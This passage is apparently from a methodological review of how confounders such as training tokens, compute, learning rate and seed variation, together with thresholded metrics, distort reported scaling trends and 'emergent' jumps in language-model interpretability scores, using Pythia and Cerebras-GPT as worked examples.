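| Tokens per parameter | b + c | What changes if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model? |
| Training compute | b − c | For a fixed budget, how does a larger model with less training compare with a smaller one with more? |
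| Loss | b minus some multiple of c | Of two models that predict text equally well, does the larger one score higher? |
| Fraction of the run completed | b in Pythia, b + c where tokens grow with size | Do models at the same stage of their learning-rate schedules differ? |

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by training tokens, so in the compute row, a model ten times as large can be trained on only a tenth as many tokens. In the loss row, the multiple depends on how much the loss falls with more parameters and with more text.

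These slopes can differ a lot. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, that the chip company Cerebras trained on the Pile, the same collection of text that Pythia uses. Cerebras followed the rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study that about 20 tokens per parameter give the best model for a given amount of compute, so the smallest model was trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion.

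Dey and colleagues also measured both suites' average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks, which shows how the token rule affects a trend, although accuracy is not an interpretability score. In Pythia, accuracy rises from 0.513 at 2.8B to 0.562 at 12B, a slope of about 0.08 per tenfold increase in size. In Cerebras-GPT, it rises from 0.462 at 2.7B to 0.570 at 13B, a slope of about 0.16. If the token rule is the only relevant difference, b is 0.08 and b + c is 0.16, so c is also 0.08 and the slope at equal compute should be close to zero.

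Pythia 2.8B and Cerebras-GPT 6.7B allow a check because they took almost the same compute, 6.1 and 6.3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The Cerebras model is more than twice as large but saw less than half as much text, and the two accuracies are nearly equal, at 0.513 and 0.512. Agreement this close is partly luck, since each slope is based on two models and the suites differ in other ways. Still, the slope for the same kind of score doubles or disappears depending on what is matched.

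The amount of training per parameter can change the shape of a trend as well as its slope. When Dey and colleagues plotted accuracy against size on logarithmic axes, the Cerebras-GPT models followed a straight line, while the Pythia and OPT curves bent away from it. Someone who had only Pythia might report diminishing returns to size, but at least part of the bend occurs because larger Pythia models get fewer training tokens per parameter.

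Matching models on loss needs particular care because size affects loss. If larger models were easier to interpret only because they predict text better, models with equal loss would show no difference, even though making a model larger would still raise its interpretability score. An equal-loss comparison therefore tests whether size affects interpretability other than by improving prediction. Studies of sudden changes in ability sometimes plot loss on the horizontal axis for a similar reason. The pair above also comes close to an equal-loss comparison, with losses of 1.720 and 1.704 on the Pile's test text.

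### What checkpoints add

Each Pythia model has saved checkpoints at many token counts. If a dataset includes every size at every checkpoint, size and tokens are uncorrelated, so a regression can estimate b and c separately.

The equation above may also need a third term, size multiplied by tokens, because the effect of training can depend on size. Biderman and colleagues measured how much better models did at multiplication when the numbers in a problem were common in the training text than when they were rare. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, this gap at step 13,000 was 0.6 points for the 160M model and 11.6 points for the 12B model. At the end of training, the gaps were 3.0 and 62.4 points. The difference between the two sizes had therefore grown about fivefold, which the equation can't represent without the third term.

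The same measurements lead to three different conclusions about the change from 2.8B to 12B. For two of the rules, the exact match is at about step 33,500, but the nearest checkpoint in the published results is slightly later, at step 39,000.

| Matching rule | Gap at 2.8B | Gap at 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 66.6 (step 143,000) | 62.4 (step 143,000) |
| Roughly equal tokens per parameter | 30.6 (step 39,000) | 62.4 (step 143,000) |
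| Roughly equal compute | 66.6 (step 143,000) | 37.8 (step 39,000) |

With equal tokens the effect seems to level off above 2.8B. With equal tokens per parameter it doubles, and with equal compute it falls by almost half. A paper that reported any one of these rows as "the effect of scale" would omit what was held equal, which determines whether the effect levels off, grows or shrinks.

Extra checkpoints still do not make up for a shortage of models. When every size has the same set of checkpoints, ordinary regression gives the same b as a line fitted to each model's average over its checkpoints. The estimate of c has a similar problem, because a run that is unusual at step 60,000 will probably be unusual at step 61,000. A simple remedy is to fit one slope against tokens for each run and treat the eight slopes as the data. Even these slopes are not fully independent in Pythia, because the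 models all train on the same text at the same step and an odd batch could affect them all.

A second limitation is that the learning rate changes during training. In Pythia, it climbs to its peak over the first 1,430 steps and then declines along a cosine curve, reaching 10% of the peak at step 143,000. Halfway through a run, it is still at about 55% of its peak, whereas in a run planned to be half as long it would have fallen to 10% by then. A mid-run checkpoint therefore differs from a finished shorter run with the same number of tokens, and the c estimated from checkpoints mixes the effect of training on more text with the effect of a falling learning rate.

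Matching tokens per parameter inside Pythia is hard because models of different sizes reach the same ratio at different points in their learning-rate schedules. The 12B model finishes training at 25 tokens per parameter. The 6.9B model passed that ratio near step 82,800, with its learning rate at about 45% of its peak, and the 1.4B model passed it near step 17,100, at about 97%. The 70M model reached it around step 850, while its learning rate was still rising and slightly before the point at which Trott found strong 1-back attention appearing at every size he tested. A trend across the eight matched checkpoints would therefore compare a finished model with models at progressively earlier stages of their schedules. It would be better to train the shorter runs to completion, or to resume from each checkpoint and let the learning rate decay.

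### Learning rate and other differences within Pythia

Peak learning rate falls from 0.0010 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B. Lowering the rate is normal practice because large models tend to become unstable at rates that suit small ones, but it adds a second confounder. Across the eight models, the logarithms of size and peak learning rate have a correlation of −0.97. Including both in a regression makes the standard error of the size slope about 4.4 times as large as in a regression on size alone, assuming the same residual error. For a slope of 0.06, a standard error of 0.01 would rise to 0.044, which is too large to distinguish the slope from zero.

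Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, reports a trend that illustrates the difficulty. The method fits two numbers to the weights in each of a model's matrices, one for the shape of their distribution and one for their typical magnitude. Neither number measures what a component responds to or whether anyone could understand it, so neither is an interpretability score. They are useful here because they are easy to measure precisely and because optimisation theory predicts that learning rate affects them.

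In five finished Pythia models, the average weight magnitude fell from 0.0224 at 70M to 0.0149 at 6.9B. Ding compared it with the square root of the ratio of peak learning rate to *weight decay*, a setting that continually shrinks the weights during training. Theory for this type of optimiser suggests that weights settle at a size related to that ratio. The correlation was 0.94 and stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 when any one model was left out.

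The results do not establish that learning rate, rather than size, explains the trend. The same five magnitudes have a slightly stronger correlation, −0.96, with the logarithm of model size. Weight decay was the same for all five models, so only learning rate changed the ratio, and it fell almost in step with increasing size.

The 410M and 1.0B models help a little to separate size from learning rate because they share a peak learning rate. Their average magnitudes are 0.0190 and 0.0191, whereas a line fitted to size would predict a fall of about 0.0014 between them. This favours learning rate as the explanation, but it is only one pair, and the two models also differ in depth and number format. The square-root formula does not fit closely either, as individual models deviate from it by 7% to 36%. Ding concludes that the formula matches the direction of the trend but not its magnitude, and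 says that size, width, depth, learning rate and the scaling of initial weights all vary together.

Ding's measurements also show that an unfinished run can be misleading. In the 70M model, the magnitude of the attention heads' output weights peaked around step 10,000 and then fell by 46% by the end of training, while in the 6.9B model it was still rising at the last checkpoint. Measured in the optimiser's natural time units, which account for learning rate and weight decay, the 70M run lasted 1.43 units and the 6.9B run lasted 0.17. Both runs completed 143,000 steps, so "equal fraction of training" can also mean different things for different models.

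The remaining differences within Pythia are smaller or affect only some models:

- The 6.9B model's initial weights follow a different scaling rule from those of the 70M to 1.0B models, according to Ding's measurements of the untrained networks.
- All the models used the same batch size. For models below 1 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues describe it as four to eight times the standard, so a constant setting was an unusual choice for some sizes and a conventional one for others.
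- In a preliminary version of the suite, the learning rate fell to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but only to 10% of its peak for the rest, and three of the models used batches twice as large. Biderman and colleagues replaced that version in March 2023, but it remains available for download.
- The 1.0B model trained in a different number format. EleutherAI's documentation explains that training in fp16, a 16-bit format, corrupted the model through sudden rises in loss late in the run. The group used bf16 instead, which stores numbers less precisely but covers a wider range.

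The 1.0B model has other problems. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) studied whether a model's recent weight updates predict its next ones. They processed seven Pythia sizes from 14M to 1.4B but excluded 1.0B from every comparison across sizes. Their records list its bf16 format and a training log pieced together from three runs after restarts. They also found that the published checkpoint for step 116,000 is wrong. The checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 closely resemble each other, but the one at 116,000 appears to come from a different run. The error dates from the first upload, and users who download the weights cannot repair it.

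A study that follows structures through training could easily mistake the bad checkpoint for a sudden reorganisation and recovery inside the network, a risk that doesn't arise if the study uses only finished models. Wang and colleagues mask every measurement whose time window includes that checkpoint. Their main result for Pythia is that biases and normalisation parameters change more predictably than the large weight matrices do. This result doesn't depend on a trend with size, because it compares parts within the same model. They caution that their evidence does not establish that it holds for larger models.

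Leaving out the 1.0B model has little effect on the estimated slope. On a logarithmic axis, the model sits almost exactly at the centre of the original eight sizes, where a point hardly affects the steepness of the line. If its score were wrong by 0.10, the slope would change by less than 0.001 per tenfold increase in size. The exclusion would matter more for a claim that the score rises at every step or that the trend bends near one billion parameters. Reporting the analysis with and without the model would cover both cases.

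### The same trends under two token rules

A trend is more convincing if it appears in model suites that followed different rules about training tokens. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in its study of *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of a language model to favour a word merely because it appeared earlier in the text. The paper measures this behaviour and doesn't look for the components that produce it, but the same design would work equally well for an interpretability score.

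Each test prompt is a factual question, such as what the capital of Germany is, preceded by a short context containing a wrong answer or an unrelated word. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much the context raised the *logit* of that answer or word, which is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They used four kinds of context. Counterfactual context is a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", related context is a true statement on a similar topic, irrelevant context is a true statement on a different topic, and random context is a single unrelated word such as "Calculator".

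They fitted a power law in model size to each kind, using all seven Cerebras-GPT models and then Pythia models from 410M to 12B. A negative exponent means larger models are less easily distracted.

| Context | Exponent in Cerebras-GPT (95% interval) | Exponent in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 (−0.44 to −0.22) | −0.26 |
| Related | −0.14 (−0.16 to −0.11) | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.13) | +0.08 |
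| Random | +0.22 (+0.14 to +0.30) | +0.16 |

The logit boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. All four exponents have the same sign in Pythia.

This agreement is informative because the suites' documentation shows that they set training tokens differently. Cerebras-GPT keeps tokens per parameter near 20 at every size, so its trends can't come from small models having trained longer for their size. Pythia keeps total tokens constant, so its trends can't come from large models having trained on more text. Neither token variable alone can therefore explain a trend that appears in both suites.

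In the earlier equation, with the logarithm of the boost as the score, the Pythia slope estimates b and the Cerebras-GPT slope estimates b + c. For counterfactual contexts these are −0.26 and −0.33, so c is about −0.07. For random contexts c is about +0.06. The slope at equal compute, b − c, would then be roughly −0.19 for counterfactual contexts and +0.10 for random ones, so matching on compute would not change the signs either. These figures are rough because the two suites cover different size ranges and c includes the effect of every other difference between them.

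The opposite signs also make the results harder to attribute to a confounder. A part of the training recipe that made all logit shifts smaller in larger models would lower all four exponents. To explain these results, a confounder would have to reduce the influence of meaningful contexts and increase that of meaningless ones in larger models.

The trends still have several possible explanations. Peak learning rate falls with size in both suites, from 0.0006 to 0.00012 in Cerebras-GPT. Larger models in both are also deeper and wider, and both suites were trained on the Pile. Each size has only one training run, although the Cerebras-GPT intervals reflect the scatter of those runs around the fitted line. In both suites, larger models also have lower loss, so the trends might depend on loss rather than size.

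Existing models could help test two of these. Dey and colleagues trained five more models, from 111M to 2.7B, with *maximal update parameterization*, which adjusts initial weights and per-layer learning rates so that settings tuned on a small model also suit larger ones. All five have a nominal peak learning rate of 0.006. The rate in some layers still changes with model size, but by a different rule, so a trend that also appeared in these models would be harder to attribute to learning rate. For loss, the obvious comparison is again between Pythia 2.8B and Cerebras-GPT 6.7B. If entrainment depends on loss alone, the two models should show nearly the same amount. If it depends on size, the Cerebras model should be less affected by false statements and more affected by random words.

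The suites become more alike as model size increases. Pythia 12B was trained on 25 tokens per parameter and Cerebras-GPT 13B on 20, with nearly equal compute and losses of 1.582 and 1.572. A large difference between these two on any interpretability score would therefore point to something other than the number of training tokens, such as the architecture or tokenizer. Most of the contrast between the token rules comes from the small models. Pythia 160M was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the slightly smaller Cerebras-GPT 111M was trained on 2.2 billion, with learning rate warmup taking up about a sixth of its training.

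### Comparisons across families

Adding more model families guards against the peculiarities of one recipe, but families also differ in training text, architecture and tokenizer. Different tokenizers make token counts less comparable, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces fits more text into the same number of tokens. Dey and colleagues had to convert losses to a common vocabulary before they could compare the suites.

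Model families can also share a confounder. Pythia and OPT models of every size were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fall as model size increases in both families. The longest curve in Dravid and colleagues' study of recurring neurons matches Pythia with OPT, so it has this confounder on both sides.

Ding's wider collection of models shows how large family differences can be. Average weight magnitude varies by a factor of 1.5 across the five Pythia sizes, which span a hundredfold range in parameter count. Among models from other families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it varies almost ninefold, from 0.0026 in Mistral-7B to 0.0225 in Qwen3-8B. It differs fivefold even between two generations of the OLMo family, OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which have the same nominal size and the same published learning rate and weight decay.

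With family differences of that size, a line through all the models at once can point the wrong way. Suppose one family scores 0.50 at 1 billion parameters and 0.53 at 3 billion, while another scores 0.40 at 7 billion and 0.42 at 13 billion. The score rises with size in both families, but a single line through the four points slopes downwards. The usual solution is to give each family its own height and estimate the slope only from differences within families:

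y = a(family) + b·log10(size) + error

Comparing models only within each family removes any difference that affects all of a family's models equally. It doesn't remove a confounder that changes with size inside each family, as tokens per parameter do in Pythia. A family with only one size also contributes nothing to the slope. Ding's collection contains twelve models from seven families, but only Pythia and Qwen2.5 have more than one size. Average magnitude falls with size in Pythia but rises in Qwen2.5, from 0.0138 at 7B to 0.0171 at 14B. The two Qwen2.5 models have the same published learning rate, which fits the idea that the fall in Pythia comes from learning rate, although two models are very weak evidence.

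A cleaner approach is to train model families specifically for the comparison. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained the Pythia transformer and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They used six seeds for each and gave all 18 models the same tokenizer and the same text in the same order. Any consistent difference between the three groups must then come from architecture or from the small remaining differences in size. They found very little difference in behaviour. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities the models gave to words in a test set correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures.

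The wider study covers 1,418 "model instances", including Pythia models up to 12B parameters. But the 18 models in the controlled runs all had between 130 and 169 million parameters, and each was trained on only about two billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues could therefore separate architecture from data at one size. To separate both from a trend with size, they would need to repeat the parallel training at several sizes and state a rule for how tokens and learning rate change between them.

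## Metrics with a cut-off and apparent jumps

A study can have plenty of sizes, repeated runs and a well-matched training recipe and still give the wrong impression of how a score changes with size, because the shape of the curve also depends on the metric. The problem is worst with *cut-off metrics*, which count only what passes a fixed threshold. The share of neurons rated above 0.7 is one example. Another is *exact match*, which gives credit for an answer only if every token is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes such a metric as

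A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous score, τ is the threshold and A is the proportion of cases that pass. A can change sharply with model size even if the distribution of Z changes smoothly.

### Three explanations for a jump

Suppose that a score is close to zero in three models and high in a fourth, larger one. There are at least three explanations:

- In an *apparent jump*, the continuous score behind the metric rises by about as much at this step as at earlier ones, and only the metric makes the step look large.
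- In *steep but smooth growth*, the continuous score does rise faster here, but models of intermediate size would fill the gap.
- In a *real discontinuity*, the continuous score changes by about the same amount no matter how close together the two sizes are.

A real discontinuity is hard to establish because no suite has models arbitrarily close in size. The four GPT-3 models that outside researchers could query in early 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase. Researchers can show at most that nearly all of the change falls within the smallest step tested.

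The debate about jumps began with language models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. All three explanations fit that definition. Applying it also requires deciding how high a score must be before a model "has" the ability, which introduces a cut-off even when the score is continuous.

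### The argument that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported emergent abilities are apparent jumps. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, the probability that they get any one token right rises smoothly.
2. Researchers score the models with a metric that distorts this probability. Exact match is non-linear. Multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous, since a question scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.
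3. The plotted score therefore stays near its floor and then climbs steeply, although nothing sudden has happened in the models.

Exact match distorts trends because it requires every token to be right. If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
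|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

In this table, per-token accuracy rises by 19 points while exact match rises by 79. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, exact match would be 0.001, so a model that gets half the tokens right appears unable to do the task.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss on each token falls as a power law. If N is model size, k is the number of tokens in the answer, and c and α are positive constants, then

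exact match = exp(−k·(N/c)^(−α))

Taking logarithms gives −ln(exact match) = k·(N/c)^(−α). This quantity falls by the same factor for every tenfold increase in model size, whatever the length of the answer. Published accuracies are therefore enough to check whether a jump is consistent with smooth growth.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a striking example of a sudden breakthrough. Accuracy was 1% in a 6-billion-parameter model, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The negative natural logarithms of these accuracies are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, which give a power-law exponent α of 0.78 between the two smaller models and 0.93 between the two larger ones. A power law through the two smaller models predicts 72% at 175 billion parameters, though rounding in the 1% figure alone could put the prediction anywhere from 63%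 to 81%. The jump to 80% is therefore about what smooth growth would produce. This calculation was made in hindsight from three models, but it doesn't require knowing how many tokens the answers contain.

The formula also limits what the metric can explain. For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of 22. With an exponent of 0.5, that takes a 480-fold increase in model size. If exact match rose that much between two models only three times apart in size, the loss would have to be falling far faster than that, and the metric alone would not explain the rise. Longer answers shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper, so more of its flat part falls among the sizes that people have tested.

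Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. In a hand-annotated list of its emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two metrics, because if most results came from them, most jumps would too.

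Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with small image models is more directly relevant to interpretability. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the count stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the networks grew. This shows that a cut-off can create a jump, but not that a cut-off created any particular published jump. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

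### Neurons, edges and features above a threshold

Interpretability papers often report how many things pass a threshold. Suppose the neurons in each of five models have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean rises in equal steps from 0.40 in the smallest model to 0.60 in the largest.

| Mean score | Share above 0.3 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
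| 0.40 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 0.45 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 0.62% |
| 0.50 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.55 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.60 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the share of interpretable neurons rises more than a hundredfold across the five models, while the mean score rises by half. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share rises almost in a straight line, and with 0.3 it levels off. Papers using the same five models could therefore report explosive growth, steady growth or saturation, depending on the cut-off.

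The jump becomes more abrupt when the neurons are more alike. If the standard deviation were 0.02 and the cut-off 0.5, the five shares would be 0%, 0.6%, 50%, 99.4% and 100%. Almost all the change would occur in two steps, even though the mean still rises by 0.05 at every step.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) report such a count in *CLIP-Dissect*. Their method gives each neuron in a vision model a short description and a similarity score for how well the description fits. They call a neuron interpretable if its score is above 0.16, the lowest cut-off at which the neurons that pass have an average description quality of at least 0.75. By this rule, 69.7% of neurons are interpretable in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of places, and 77.8% in a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a general image collection.

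If the scores in both networks were normally distributed with the same spread, that gap of eight points would correspond to a difference in means of a quarter of a standard deviation. Raising the cut-off by two standard deviations would change the shares to about 7% and 11%. The larger network would then seem to have over 50% more interpretable neurons instead of 12% more, with no change in either network. (The two networks also learned from different images, so neither figure isolates size.)

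A safer practice is to vary the cut-off and see which conclusions change. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) does this in a study of how neurons develop during training. The number of interpretable neurons changed with the cut-off, but later layers had more of them at every cut-off that any neurons passed. Only the ordering of the layers is therefore robust. The right cut-off also depends on the tool that supplies the neuron descriptions, so researchers can't simply reuse one tool's cut-off with another.

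Measurements of circuit size have the same problem. Researchers often find a circuit by computing an attribution score for each *edge* (a connection between two components) and keeping the edges that score above a threshold. The score measures how much the edge contributed to an output. Suppose that the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.010 and that the threshold is 0.050. The circuit then contains 0.67% of the edges. If every score rises by 20%, it contains 1.55%, so the number of edges in the circuit more than doubles.

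The same issue arises when researchers count a sparse autoencoder feature as "found" if its match with a known concept exceeds some level. A metric that requires several conditions to hold at once behaves like exact match. If a circuit counts as present only when all five of its expected attention heads pass a test, and each head passes independently with probability 0.80, the circuit counts as present 33% of the time. If the probability per head rises to 0.95, it counts as present 77% of the time.

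### Rates too low to measure

A cut-off also wastes data, because every item below it is recorded only as a failure. A test of n items gives results in steps of 1/n, so it usually returns zero when the true rate is far below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limited *resolution* and treat it as a separate cause of apparent jumps. When they generated more test questions for the two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the tasks.

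Suppose a study uses the cut-off of 0.7 in the neuron example and samples 100 neurons from each model. It would find no interpretable neurons in the smallest model 87% of the time, and none in the next one 54% of the time. A typical set of counts would be 0, 0, 2, 7 and 16, so interpretable neurons would seem to first appear in the third model, although all five models contain them. To have a 95% chance of finding one in the smallest model, the study would need to sample about 2,200 neurons, whereas about 60 per model were enough to estimate an average score well in the earlier example.

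A count of zero should therefore be reported with an upper limit on the true rate. If none of n independent items passes, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 neurons. Zeros also can't be included in a log-log fit, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving out the models with zero counts biases the fit, since small models then appear in it only when they happen to score unusually high.

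### A tipping point that remains under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remain under a continuous score, so not all jumps are due to the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text collection, tokenizer and basic architecture.

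When Du and colleagues plotted performance against training loss instead of model size, models of different sizes followed the same curves. On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

For the exam questions, they replaced accuracy with two continuous scores. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, had the same tipping point as accuracy. The second was the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. It improved even before the tipping point, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

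Du and colleagues explain why a lower Brier score does not always mean that a model knows more. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge, and the models went below 0.75 only after the tipping point. Schaeffer and colleagues had used Brier scores to argue that jumps disappear in LaMDA, a family of Google models. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, although they had to guess how the scores were normalised.

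This is good evidence that some abilities start to improve only after a period of no measurable progress, and that thresholding doesn't explain the delay. It isn't evidence of a discontinuity, because Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually once loss falls below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues summarise the result as persisting "performance jumps". Almost all the evidence below that loss comes from the three large training runs, since the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tests. For the word problems, Du and colleagues report only exact match.

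A bend in a continuous interpretability score would be interesting in its own right, and a researcher could report the model size where it occurs. But calling it a jump would suggest that the structure appears fully formed at that size.

### Training runs that fall into two groups

Variation between random seeds can produce another kind of jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers and to count, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. They tested the models on longer sequences than they were trained on. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the probability of a run landing in the successful cluster generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when that cluster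 became the larger one.

In an invented example, failed runs score 0.05 and successful ones 0.95, and the chance of success across five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average scores are 0.14, 0.32, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.86, which form a straight line. But no run scores 0.50, so the average at the middle size describes none of the models. A group that trained one model per size would see a single clean jump 57% of the time, at a size that depends on luck. In most other cases, its scores would go up and down.

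Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test set, which gives a continuous score. The runs still formed two clusters. A continuous score can also create clusters, because a smooth S-shaped function can push widely spread values towards two extremes. But clusters in the loss are harder to explain this way than clusters in a score confined between 0 and 1.

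They then tested the published Qwen2.5 models. Training large models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a cluster near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. For the smaller model, a statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the continuous loss on the exam questions formed a single cluster (p < 0.001), while the training loss formed one smooth cluster.

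The addition and counting experiments establish the mechanism convincingly, at least in small networks. The Qwen2.5 results are less general. Accuracy near 0% on four-option questions is far below what guessing would give, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to models that fail to answer in the required format. The two clusters may therefore mostly reflect whether a model relearned the format after an unusual kind of damage. Nobody has shown the same split across 80 full training runs of a large language model.

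The study also contains something close to a real discontinuity. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. These were the smallest possible increases in depth and width, so there were no intermediate sizes to test. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the change in the wrong place.

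These scores don't measure interpretability, but internal structures could easily split between seeds in the same way, as the position of Trott's 1-back heads did.

### Disagreement about what counts as a jump

To search BIG-Bench for jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues used an *emergence score* from earlier work. For scores that rise with size, it is

emergence score = (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

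Berti and colleagues object that this criterion misses obvious jumps. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5. They say that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and they suggest that 20 to 100 might also qualify, but their example would fail even this looser standard. The text of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper does not give the cut-off of 100. It says that the score only suggests emergence, which is why they also used the hand-annotated list.

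Their point is still sound. If the four figures are exact-match scores and the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, a power law through the first three models would put the fourth at just over 30%. The actual 90% is far higher, so smooth growth distorted by the metric doesn't explain it. The emergence score can't show this, and it also depends heavily on which model sizes exist. Adding a fifth model scoring 55% between the last two would reduce the emergence score from 8.5 to 3.3.

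Berti and colleagues also question token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance still shows that the models' outputs were changing gradually, so this objection doesn't restore the claim of a jump. But it does show that a continuous score may measure something different from the original one. In interpretability, replacing "the circuit reproduces the behaviour" with "the average edge score" would similarly change what is measured.

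*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a related objection. People often care about the non-linear metric itself, because a program that is 95% correct may not run. Researchers may also think of a suitable linear metric only after seeing the jump, too late to help them predict it. Similarly, a partial circuit may not be useful to someone who needs a complete one to audit a model. The objection is a good reason to keep reporting thresholded scores, but it is not evidence about whether a network's internal structure changed abruptly.

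Pooling many models doesn't resolve the disagreement either. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed 5,755 publicly ranked models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. But a curve through all the models would also be smooth if each family jumped at a different size.

### Telling the cases apart

Four checks distinguish between most of these possibilities.

| Explanation | Continuous score | Other thresholds | Intermediate sizes | Repeated runs |
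|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent jump | Changes evenly | Jump moves or disappears | Fill the gap | One cluster that shifts gradually |
| Steep but smooth growth | Rises faster around the jump | Jump stays at roughly the same size | Fill the gap | One cluster that shifts quickly |
| Two groups of runs | Jumps in single runs but not in the average | Little effect between the clusters | Individual runs still land in one cluster or the other | Two clusters whose shares change |
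| Real discontinuity | Jumps | Jump stays at the same size | One step still contains nearly all of the change | Every run changes at the same size |

Plotting the continuous score beside the thresholded one takes almost no extra work, because researchers must already have the continuous score to apply a threshold. A histogram for each model is better still, since it shows whether all neurons improved slightly or a few improved a lot. If a paper gives only the share of neurons above the threshold, readers can convert the shares to positions on a normal curve. Shares of 0.13%, 0.62%, 2.3%, 6.7% and 15.9% become −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1, which rise in equal steps of 0.5. This conversion works only if the scores are roughly normal and equally spread in every model.

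Several continuous scores give better evidence of a jump than one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that word length, vocabulary and other continuous measures changed abruptly together, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation. Such agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of any one metric explains the jump. It is still weaker evidence than several independent confirmations, because a single change in a model's output can affect all the measures at once.

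Varying the threshold is just as easy. A paper that uses 0.7 could also report results at 0.5 and 0.6, or plot the share at every possible threshold. If the model size at which the jump occurs changes with the threshold, the paper shouldn't describe that size as critical.

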